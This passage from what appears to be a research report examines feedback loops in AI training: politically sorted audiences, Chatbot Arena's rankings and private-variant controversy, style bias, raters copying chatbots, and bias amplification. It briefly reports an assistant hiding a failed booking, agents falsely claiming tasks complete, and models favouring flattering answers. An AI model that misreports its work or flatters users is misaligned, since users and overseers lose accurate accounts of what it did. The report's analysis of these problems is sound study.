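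A gap of 19.9 points is large for a market, but it still leaves each system with a fairly mixed audience. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans chose between two systems, about 60% of each party would pick the one closer to its views. Each system's audience would then be split roughly 60/40, far from the 90/10 split the researchers used for training.

Sorting can be much stronger when the political difference is obvious. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people could choose between a fact-checking chatbot designed to lean left and one designed to lean right. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, and among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and no moderates, the left bot's audience would be about 71% liberal and the right bot's about 85% conservative. Real audiences would be less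 uniform because they include moderates, 75.4% of whom chose the left bot.

### Training on a politically sorted audience

Törnberg and colleagues trained copies of a model on mostly Democratic or mostly Republican feedback, and the copies disagreed on 12% to 41% of new questions. The researchers built this feedback from survey data, using the 500 training questions on which the parties differed most. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and each of 50 synthetic users marked the answer most popular in their party as better and the least popular as worse. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimization.

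This method exaggerates how much the parties disagree. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans choose answer A over answer B. In a real audience that is 90% Democratic, 66% would prefer A. In the synthetic audience, every Democrat prefers A and every Republican prefers B, so the figure is 90%. For an audience that is 90% Republican, the synthetic figure is 10%, while the real one would be 34%. The training signals for the two copies are 80 points apart, when real opinions would put them 32 points apart.

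Disagreement also depended on the strength of training. With a lower learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two, the copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B disagreed on only 3.1% of new questions, and those of Mistral-7B on 3.8%. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, disagreement increased with repetition. It rose from 20.6% to 32.9% as the number of synthetic users per question went from 10 to 50, although the questions and the party split stayed the same.

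The researchers next removed one subject at a time from training and tested the copies on it. The subjects were foreign policy, economic policy, government and the media, and cultural issues including immigration. The two Qwen2.5-1.5B copies still gave different answers 39.8% of the time with the original wording of the prompt and 33.7% with another. In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave more Democratic answers on average. A developer could therefore change a model's answers on immigration using only feedback on other subjects.

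The other models generalized less to new subjects. Mistral-7B moved in a consistent political direction mainly on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS-20B's copies often disagreed, but the direction of the disagreement varied with the subject and the prompt. The foreign policy test had only eight usable questions, too few to show much about any of the models.

### Pooling feedback across audiences

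Pooling feedback, by replacing each copy's own audience with the whole survey population, reduced disagreement between the two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B at every step.

| Feedback from the general population | Questions on which the copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The last row also helps make up for the main experiment's lack of a pair of copies trained on the same kind of audience. With full pooling, both copies drew their feedback separately from the same population, so the remaining 3.8% is a rough measure of how much they differ by chance. If chance contributed a similar amount without pooling, it accounts for little of the 31.9%. These are single runs on the smallest model, so the exact figures may not hold for other runs or models.

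Competitors would find it hard to pool all their feedback. A company can collect feedback from a representative group of people, but it can't train on the ratings a rival gets from its customers. It could instead give more weight to the groups that are scarce among its own users. To do that, it would have to know or guess users' politics, and assume that the few conservatives who use a mostly liberal product resemble those who avoid it. The ones who use it may well have chosen it because they are more moderate.

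Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets, common evaluations and independent audits, but note that companies have reasons to keep their data private and to cater to their existing customers. A pool of people giving feedback that represents the population also gives the majority's view the most weight, so someone has to decide which minority views to protect.

### Choice and training in a simulation

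Nobody has observed the whole spiral in people. The researchers used a simulation to combine the effect of politics on choice with the effect of feedback on models. It had 5,000 users and four models, each with a position from −1 (left) to 1 (right). In each of 100 rounds, users tended to choose the model closest to their own position, and each model then moved towards its users' average feedback:

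$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,(\bar{f}_t - z_t) - \lambda z_t$$

Here *z* is the model's position and *f̄* is the average feedback from its audience. η sets how far feedback moves the model in one round. λ pulls every model back towards the centre, as a developer might by penalising departures from a neutral starting point.

Suppose that a model's audience stays 90% Republican. The simulated parties centre on −0.4 and 0.4, so the average feedback is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. The model stops moving when the two forces balance, at

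$$z^* = \frac{\eta}{\eta + \lambda}\,\bar{f}$$

With the researchers' standard values of 0.05 for η and 0.01 for λ, the model stops at about 0.27. Raising λ to 0.05 reduces this to 0.16. If only 60% of the audience is Republican, the average feedback is 0.08, and the model stops at about 0.07 with the standard values. In the full simulation, the audience also changes as the model moves, which can make a small initial difference grow.

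Models that began slightly to the left or right of the others generally kept that order as they moved apart. When the researchers randomly reassigned users' feedback among the models, the separation largely disappeared, although people still chose models as before. The separation therefore depended both on users' choices and on each model learning from its own users.

| Step in the spiral | Best available evidence |
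|---|---|
| Party identity predicts which model people choose | Experiments with people |
| Feedback from different audiences makes models differ | Open models with up to 20 billion parameters, trained on synthetic feedback |
| People respond politically to differences created by such training | Assumed in the simulation |
| Choice and training reinforce each other over time | Simulation only |

The simulation's main setting also assumes that users react strongly to politics, with a value near the top of the range the researchers considered plausible. The 19.9-point gap could arise because people react strongly to small differences between models or weakly to large ones, and the researchers could not tell which. When the simulation used weaker reactions or a stronger pull towards the centre, the initial differences did not grow. The experiments are compatible with both this result and growing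 differences.

### Price, quality and personalised answers

The simulated users weigh political distance and, in some runs, staying with the same model, but not price or quality. Real customers may choose whichever assistant is cheapest or best at coding, or the one their employer pays for. Convenience can also matter a lot. For example, few people kept using GPT-4o once it required a subscription and an extra menu choice.

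A better product attracts customers of every political view, but it can leave its competitors with one-sided audiences. If two models were equally good, one slightly left of centre and one slightly right, each might draw 60% of its users from its own side. If the left-leaning model then improved so much that it attracted about 95% of all users, the simulation's formula for choice would give it an almost evenly divided audience, with 51% leaning left and 49% leaning right. The weaker model would keep about 5% of users, and 68% of them would lean right. Quality would then moderate the model that most people use, while its rival's audience would become more one-sided.

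Many customers may also dislike political slant in any direction. In research published by the Hoover Institution, 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers instructed models to answer more neutrally, respondents on average reported more interest in using them. A developer that wanted a larger audience would therefore have a reason to reduce slant instead of following its current users. However, stated interest may not predict what people use, and the average could hide a group that prefers a partisan assistant.

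A company could also offer several models with different politics. Hall, a researcher quoted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, sees the appeal of this, because no company would appear to dictate values to everyone. But he asks whether it would be good for people to choose an AI that only tells them what they already believe.

One model can have a similar effect if it adapts its answers to each user. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on an equal mixture of Democratic and Republican preferences, with each user's party stated in the request. Mistral-7B then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen2.5-1.5B did so for only 3% to 4%. These results come from single runs. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) also links the results of standard political tests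 to models' tendency to adapt to whoever seems to be asking. Personalisation could keep a politically mixed audience using the same model, and so keep the developer's feedback balanced, even as they receive increasingly different answers.

### When protesters become someone else's customers

OpenAI knew what the GPT-4o protesters wanted, so it could respond in several ways. It restored the model, offered warmth as a setting, and eventually decided that other considerations mattered more. A developer learns less about what users want when they choose assistants by political leaning. If conservatives leave an assistant, the remaining users may approve of its answers more than before, and their ratings don't include the opinions of those who left. OpenAI risked giving a small group of protesters too much weight, while a developer that loses users this way may ignore a much larger group without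 ever deciding to.

Retiring a model can move its users from a product where their ratings have little effect on the average to one where they have much more. Suppose ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, and the 100,000 who used GPT-4o every day all left in February 2026. Their departure would barely change ChatGPT's average rating. If they all joined a companion app with 400,000 daily users, they would make up a fifth of its audience, and their taste for GPT-4o's warmth could strongly influence what the app's developer trained next. Neither Lai nor Wu followed the protesters to other products, so we don't know how many left or where they went.

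## Chatbot Arena and the use of public votes

Most developers see only how people react to their own models. Chatbot Arena, a free website launched in 2023 by researchers mainly from the University of California, Berkeley, ranks many companies' models by public votes. The site was renamed LMArena and then, in 2026, Arena. It influences the models it ranks because developers use the votes to choose which version to release, advertise the scores, and can train on the conversations.

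### From votes to a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any request, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie or mark both as bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024.

The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model gives a score to each answer, whereas the Arena gives a single score *S* to each model. It displays these scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

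$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S_B - S_A)/400}}$$

If model A has 1300 points and model B has 1250, the exponent is −50/400 = −0.125. Since 10^−0.125 is about 0.75, A wins 1/(1 + 0.75), or about 57%, of the votes between them and loses about 43%.

The formula can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as both have been compared with the same other models. The site shows some pairs more often than others, so it divides each vote by the probability of showing that pair. Recommender systems use the same method, called inverse-propensity weighting, but it works better here because the site picks the pairs and knows the probabilities.

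### Evaluation, publicity and training data

Companies can test unreleased models on the site under code names, which LMArena says helps them learn which ones to release. This is the selection route, except that the Arena's visitors judge the models instead of a company's own users. Arena (2025) counted more than 300 such tests by April 2025.

A high score is also good advertising. Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

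Developers can also train models on the conversations. A company that runs its own model for the Arena receives every request visitors send to it. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site also shares conversation data with developers of unreleased models to help them improve. Outsiders can use the public data, as Wen's team did when it trained a model against a reward model built on Arena preferences. LMArena (2026) names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models, but does not specify whether they train on the votes.

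LMArena began selling evaluations to AI companies in September 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. The companies that LMArena ranks are now also its customers, which gives it a financial reason to keep large developers satisfied, though this does not show that payment affects the public ranking.

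### Private tests and the best score

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that private testing had distorted the ranking. They combined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private model variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta had 43 if the separate leaderboard for image understanding is included. The paper found none from academic laboratories. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

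Publishing only the best variant's score inflates the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each has a true score of 1200, and luck makes the measured score 1210 or 1190 with equal probability. A developer who tests one variant gets 1200 on average. A developer who tests two and reports the higher score reports 1190 only if both are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time. The average reported score is therefore 0.75 × 1210 + 0.25 × 1190 = 1205.

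Real measurement errors are distributed more like a bell curve and shrink as votes accumulate. Against equally strong opponents and without ties, the standard error is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. The table gives the expected inflation when a developer reports the best of several equally good variants.

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
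|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues suggest larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that these figures came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

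The team also pointed out that this bias fades as new votes come in. If a variant enters the leaderboard with 1,000 votes and a score inflated by 22 points through luck, then collects 9,000 new votes, the inflation shrinks to about a tenth, or roughly 2 points.

Singh and colleagues also ran a live test. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who reports only the higher score benefits from that noise.

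Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may also be luck, but new votes will not remove any part that comes from a real difference between the versions. LMArena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

A developer who tests 27 variants on Chatbot Arena and releases the winner selects for whatever visitors like, which may be accuracy, length or a warm tone. Whether this is a benefit depends on why people vote as they do. OpenAI ran the same risk of selecting for an appealing tone when it chose a flattering version of GPT-4o through an A/B test.

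LMArena also denied that it favoured large companies. It had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and any developer could submit variants if the site had capacity. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still concluded that choosing the best score biases the ranking.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

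Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In its announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta reported a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of the model. People could not download that version, because the released weights belonged to a different one.

After criticism, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. LMArena said in a statement that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By 12 April, the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder cautioned that scores often differ only slightly, so the rank alone does not show how much worse people found this version.

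The experimental version that received the votes had different weights from the model people could download. The votes were sincere, and there is no evidence that anyone tampered with them, but more votes would only have measured the experimental version more precisely.

Meta ran its 27 private tests in the month before it released Maverick, so it may have chosen the experimental version for its Arena score. This is a guess, and it is also unknown whether Meta trained that version on Arena votes. People who downloaded Maverick did not get the version that Arena voters had liked, unlike ChatGPT users in April 2025, who received an update that test users had liked.

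### New rules for private testing

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The rule it adopted in September 2025 covers more models but is less specific. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, every model tested anonymously before release now has a "preliminary" score until it collects "enough fresh votes".

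The Arena also has a rule to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 problem. Developers who offer a model on the site before its general release can get a score immediately, but they must confirm in writing that they will release the same model. If they release a different one, the Arena removes the score until it can test the public version.

Arena's policy as of 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), already contained this requirement. It also let developers choose a system prompt for tests of public models, an option the late October policy no longer mentioned. This matters because a system prompt can change a model's tone.

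Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules that would require the Arena to publish every private result and limit how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three. In October 2026, the Arena still let developers test multiple variants if it had capacity, sent them the results privately, and let them withdraw unreleased models. The preliminary label therefore helps reduce the effect of lucky early votes, but it doesn't stop developers from repeatedly selecting the variants that suit voters' tastes.

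### Training on Arena conversations

Private variants also give developers more data. When Singh and colleagues increased Cohere's variants from one to three, the share of the Arena's requests they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

The Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. LMArena put the overall share of open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figures come to a similar 38.6% when their 8.9% for fully open-source models is included, so the two sides mostly disagree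 about whether the distribution is fair.

Developers can use old requests to prepare for new ones because visitors repeat themselves. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

To measure how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena comparisons. GPT-4o compared the copies' answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

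| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while exam results fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that Arena data mainly improves performance on the Arena and may not make a model better in general.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and no human voters. Model rankings on ArenaHard have a 98.6% correlation with those on the Arena, but a correlation across ordinary models might not hold for a model trained on Arena data. GPT-4o is also an imperfect substitute for voters, since it favours flattering answers more than people do. A model could also become much better at open-ended conversation without scoring higher on a multiple-choice exam.

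The experiment still shows that a developer with plenty of Arena data can improve its results on the kinds of questions Arena visitors ask. It used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, so it did not measure what a reward model trained on the votes would add.

In July 2025, the Arena began limiting how many votes it keeps on the most frequently repeated requests. This removes about 10% of all votes and makes preparing for popular questions less useful, but a company can still learn what visitors generally ask about.

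### Adjusting for length and formatting

A taste for long, heavily formatted answers can distort a leaderboard as well as a reward model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group then running the Arena tried to separate style from substance. It added a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

β is each model's strength after the adjustment, *z* is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly voters respond to that difference. LMSYS used length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages as its four style features. For length, it divided the difference between the two answers by their combined length, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 20/1020, or about 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as 20/60, or about 0.33. It then rescaled all four features to make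 them comparable.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each formatting feature. If two models are equally strong and one answer is a unit longer on the rescaled measure, the longer answer should win about 56% of the votes, the same advantage as a lead of about 43 rating points.

| Model | Rank before adjustment | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
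| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Formatting can matter more for a particular model than the coefficients suggest. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS adjusted only for length, but to 8th when it adjusted only for formatting.

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational. Nobody randomly assigned answers to be long or short, and a long answer may win because it explains the reasoning behind a solution. The adjustment for style can then discount useful content and underrate the model that supplied it.

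The adjustment also cannot correct for features it doesn't measure. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added tone and the number of emojis to the adjustment. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, while the number of emojis made almost no difference after controlling for the other features. With the new adjustment, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

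Neither adjustment measures whether an answer agrees with the user. A sycophantic answer of ordinary length, with a calm tone and little formatting, would keep any advantage it gained by agreeing. Adjusting the ranking also leaves the votes unchanged, so a reward model trained on them can still learn to prefer long answers.

The adjusted ranking has since become the default for text. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* shows Gemini 4 Carbon in first place in the version of 28 October 2026. The Arena made an exception for models that search the web, returning their leaderboard to the plain formula in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently.

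### Whether voters' tastes have shifted

If many models adopt the same long, cheerful style, voters may come to expect it or grow tired of it, and either change would be rater shift. The closest thing to a measurement of this is the coefficient for length, which was 0.249 in August 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025. Taken at face value, these figures mean that voters' preference for long answers hardly changed in those eight months.

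However, the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Chen and colleagues' analysis included tone and emojis, which may have accounted for some of the effect of length. The rescaling also depends on how much answers vary in length. If models had converged on a similar length, one unit on the scale would represent a smaller difference than before.

The mix of voters had changed too. According to Singh and colleagues, the share of requests in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. This change could have hidden a shift in existing voters' tastes or been mistaken for one.

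Properly testing whether AI changed Arena voters' standards would require showing the same stored pairs of answers to comparable voters in different years. Neither LMSYS nor Chen and colleagues did this. Evidence that AI changes people's standards in other settings would not settle whether it did so on the Arena.

In March 2026, the Arena began turning 10% of its one-model chats into votes between two randomly chosen models. Voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

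People may have become used to that company's style during the chat. But they may also have started with its model because they already liked it, or the new model may have continued more smoothly from a related model's text. The Arena now adjusts the scores for both biases, and the adjustment doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

### Rankings based on behaviour

In June 2026, the Arena introduced Agent Arena, a leaderboard for agents that relies less on votes. It uses signs such as whether people download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or ask it to try again. This feedback is mostly implicit, and turning it into a fair score has been difficult.

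One score, steerability, originally measured whether an agent fixed a mistake immediately after the user corrected it. An agent that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, while one that got everything right earned none. On 30 September, the Arena began to assess every turn it could judge, so agents also get credit for needing no correction.

In October, it added an Alignment Index, which covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims that a task is complete. Users might give good ratings despite these failures, as the simulated customers did when an assistant hid a failed booking. Detecting the failures without relying on users' approval could expose feedback gaming that voters reward.

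The same month, the Arena corrected its score for mistakes on the command line. The old version measured how quickly an agent recovered from an error, so it gave no credit to agents that made none. It also sometimes counted correct tests and empty search results as failures. The Arena now has a language model judge each command and counts failures per command. Many agents moved up or down as a result, although the agents had not changed.

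## Raters whose judgments AI has already changed

A developer who pays people to judge a model's answers wants human opinions, but some raters may ask a chatbot which answer is better and submit its choice as their own. Others judge for themselves after years of reading AI-written text, which may have changed what they consider a good answer. Supervision can catch some of the copying, but a change in raters' own standards is harder to detect because they are giving their sincere opinions.

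### Human labels written by a chatbot

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) hired 44 workers in June 2023 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers summarised abstracts from a medical journal in about 100 words, for a dollar per summary. ChatGPT could easily do this work, which is laborious for a person.

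To find out who had used a chatbot, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish summaries that people had written for an earlier study from summaries that ChatGPT had written from the same instructions, which it did with 99% accuracy. Of the workers' 46 distinct summaries, the classifier rated 21, or 46%, as more likely than not to have come from a language model. At a stricter threshold of 98% probability, it flagged 15, or 33%. With so few summaries, the margins of error on the two estimates together span 20% to 61%.

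The researchers also logged keystrokes. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human, which is some evidence that it rarely mislabelled human writing as AI-generated.

A follow-up study of a summarization task, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that around 30% of workers used chatbots when given no instructions about them. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this share by about half. But workers asked not to use chatbots included fewer of the essential keywords in their summaries. Summaries written with chatbots were good but too similar, so a developer may have to choose between varied human work and polished work.

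Both estimates describe 2023. Use may have grown since then as chatbots improved, or fallen where platforms enforce rules against it. Both estimates also concern writing tasks, where a chatbot saves more time than it would for a rater who only has to click on the better of two answers. But reading two long answers carefully still takes work, and the longer they are, the more tempting it is to ask a chatbot.

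Raters who copy their ratings from an AI model could bias a reward model even if they are a minority. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, commercial models acting as judges chose flattering answers far more often than people did. Suppose 30% of raters pass their comparisons to a model that picks the flattering answer 80% of the time, and the rest split evenly. The flattering answer then wins 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 59% of the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the AI model's votes alone put the flattering answer's score ln(59/41), or about 0.36, above the candid answer's.

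### How model-written labels amplify a bias

The damage can accumulate if the model that writes the labels later trains on them. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies a dataset that grows in rounds. In each round, people label some new examples and the current model labels others. The developer then trains the next model on all the examples collected so far.

One example is a dataset of photographs of healthcare workers that don't show whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. If 67% of the existing labels are "nurse", a model that maximizes accuracy labels every new picture "nurse". Doubling the dataset with these labels raises the share of nurses to 83%. A model that instead assigned "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time would keep the share at 67%, but would be right only about 56% of the time instead of 67%.

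Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if the model's average bias always stays within a small distance δ of the bias in its training data, whatever labels those data carry. To see why this keeps the loop stable, suppose the data have drifted a distance *b* from human labels. A model trained on them is then off by at most *b* + δ. Since the model writes a fraction *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the new labels, the drift can grow no further once

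$$b = \frac{k}{m+k}\,(b + \delta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{k}{m}\,\delta$$

The model itself is at most δ further off than its data, which gives the limit

$$b + \delta = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If the model writes half of the new labels, its total bias can reach at most twice δ. At 80% the limit is five times δ, and at 30% it is about 1.4 times. The formula also holds only if δ does not grow with the dataset. Without any new human labels, *m* is zero and the bias has no limit.

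In one image-recognition test, half of the pictures showed dogs and the model supplied 80% of the new labels. Over many rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy improved because the dataset was growing, so a developer could reasonably have accepted the small extra bias.

The loop was much less stable when models had to describe who was doing what in a photograph. For activities that the dataset associated mostly with women, people had labelled 70% of the subjects as female, but the first model labelled 90% of them as female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models wrote 80% of the labels and 95% when they wrote half. Here δ was about 20 points, so even the smaller of the two limits was above 100% and ruled nothing out. Over the same rounds, models labelled more of the subjects as male for activities associated with men.

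In text generation, the number of quotation marks depended on how the model chose its words. The human-written text averaged 0.1 per passage. When the model searched for the most probable continuation, its average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. When it drew words at random according to their probability, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Deliberately overfitting the model that searched for the most probable continuation lowered its average to 0.8, but also made its text less coherent and made it repeat more of its training data.

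A preference comparison can lose information in the same way as the pictures of nurses. If a chatbot always picks the more popular option, raters who copy it record the majority's preference, and the data no longer shows the disagreement.

The loop is complete only if raters consult the model they are helping to train, or an earlier version of it. If they use a competitor's chatbot, its biases enter the data instead. Taori and Hashimoto left loops between different models to later work. They also assumed that the labels people write on their own always follow the same pattern, which fails once using AI changes people's judgment.

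### People who learn a bias from AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants that tested whether people pick up a bias from AI. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, with half a second per array, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

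The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgments, and it answered "more sad" for 65.3% of new arrays. To find out why, they retrained it on correct labels with 3% switched towards "sad", and its bias was only 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, the classifier classified every array as sad. If the labels contain no other usable information, always giving the more common answer is most accurate, as with the doctors and nurses.

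Another 50 people first judged 150 arrays alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 arrays with the biased classifier. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change theirs. Glickman and Sharot measured people's first answers, so the result does not come from copying.

These first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, a large effect of 0.84 standard deviations. The share rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. People who instead saw other participants' answers showed no significant change. The researchers also misled two more groups of 50 about where the answers came from.

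| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Own "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 61.4% in the last block |
| AI | Another person | 55.3% in the last block |
| Other people | AI | 54.6% in the last block |
| Other people | Another person | 51.5% on average, no significant change |

Both the stronger bias of the AI's answers and the belief that they came from an AI therefore contributed.

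In a second experiment, an accurate AI improved people's own judgments, while a biased one made them more biased. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, working in turn with an accurate, a noisy and a biased algorithm. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points, an effect of 0.32 standard deviations. With the biased one, which overestimated by about 25 points, their estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high, an effect of 0.28.

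Both effects were larger when participants practiced longer with a single algorithm. In separate groups of 50, the biased algorithm induced a bias of 5.0 points, and the accurate one reduced errors by 3.6 points. In the experiment with all three algorithms, participants said that the accurate one had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal. A developer therefore cannot rely on raters to report whether AI has changed their judgment.

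The last experiment had 100 participants and used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Its pictures of financial managers showed white men 85% of the time. Participants who viewed such pictures picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32.4% of the time beforehand and 38.2% afterward. Among those who viewed abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

These experiments are among the clearest demonstrations that AI can change the judgments people later make on their own. But nobody trained a second AI on the altered judgments, so the experiments cover only one turn of the loop, and that it would continue is an inference. Glickman and Sharot also did not test how long the bias lasted. And judging faces or dots against a known answer differs from judging whether an assistant's advice is good.

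### Repeated ratings of the same idea

If raters' standards change over time, the same person should score the same text differently later. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. An AI system had written six of the ideas, and the seventh came from a recent paper by human researchers. Participants did not know they would see the seventh idea again in the second round.

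On a scale from 0 to 10, the repeated idea scored an average of 0.44 points higher the second time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the true average change could be zero. Individual scores were so unstable that Zhang and colleagues calculate one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before they could confidently call it a real change of opinion. The importance that participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. These results are better evidence that a single rating is noisy than that researchers' standards moved in a particular direction.

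Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first set of ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones. After the researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea, the new ideas scored 0.16 points lower.

They conclude that the apparent improvement was temporary. That is possible, but the corrected figure has a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the full original gain. The correction relies on one repeated idea per person, so it brings in much of the noise that the study found.

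The study cannot show that AI caused the change, because every participant rated AI-written ideas and there was no comparison group. Reading weaker AI ideas may have made the human-written idea look better. But participants may also have become familiar with the questionnaire, remembered the idea from the first round, or read something in the meantime that made it more convincing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate adaptation to AI from these other causes.

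### A slow loop through public opinion

AI could also change raters indirectly, by changing what the public believes. People may adopt an opinion from an assistant and repeat it in ratings and online posts, which then become training data for the next assistant. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this process could lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. They support the idea with a mathematical model, simulations and records of real chatbot use.

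In the mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person measures it repeatedly, with some random error, and tells the AI what she believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and sends back the result. Each person treats this result as independent evidence, although it already includes her own earlier belief. She therefore counts her evidence twice and reports a more confident belief, which the AI passes on to everyone.

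Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. The group is certain to settle on a wrong value if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

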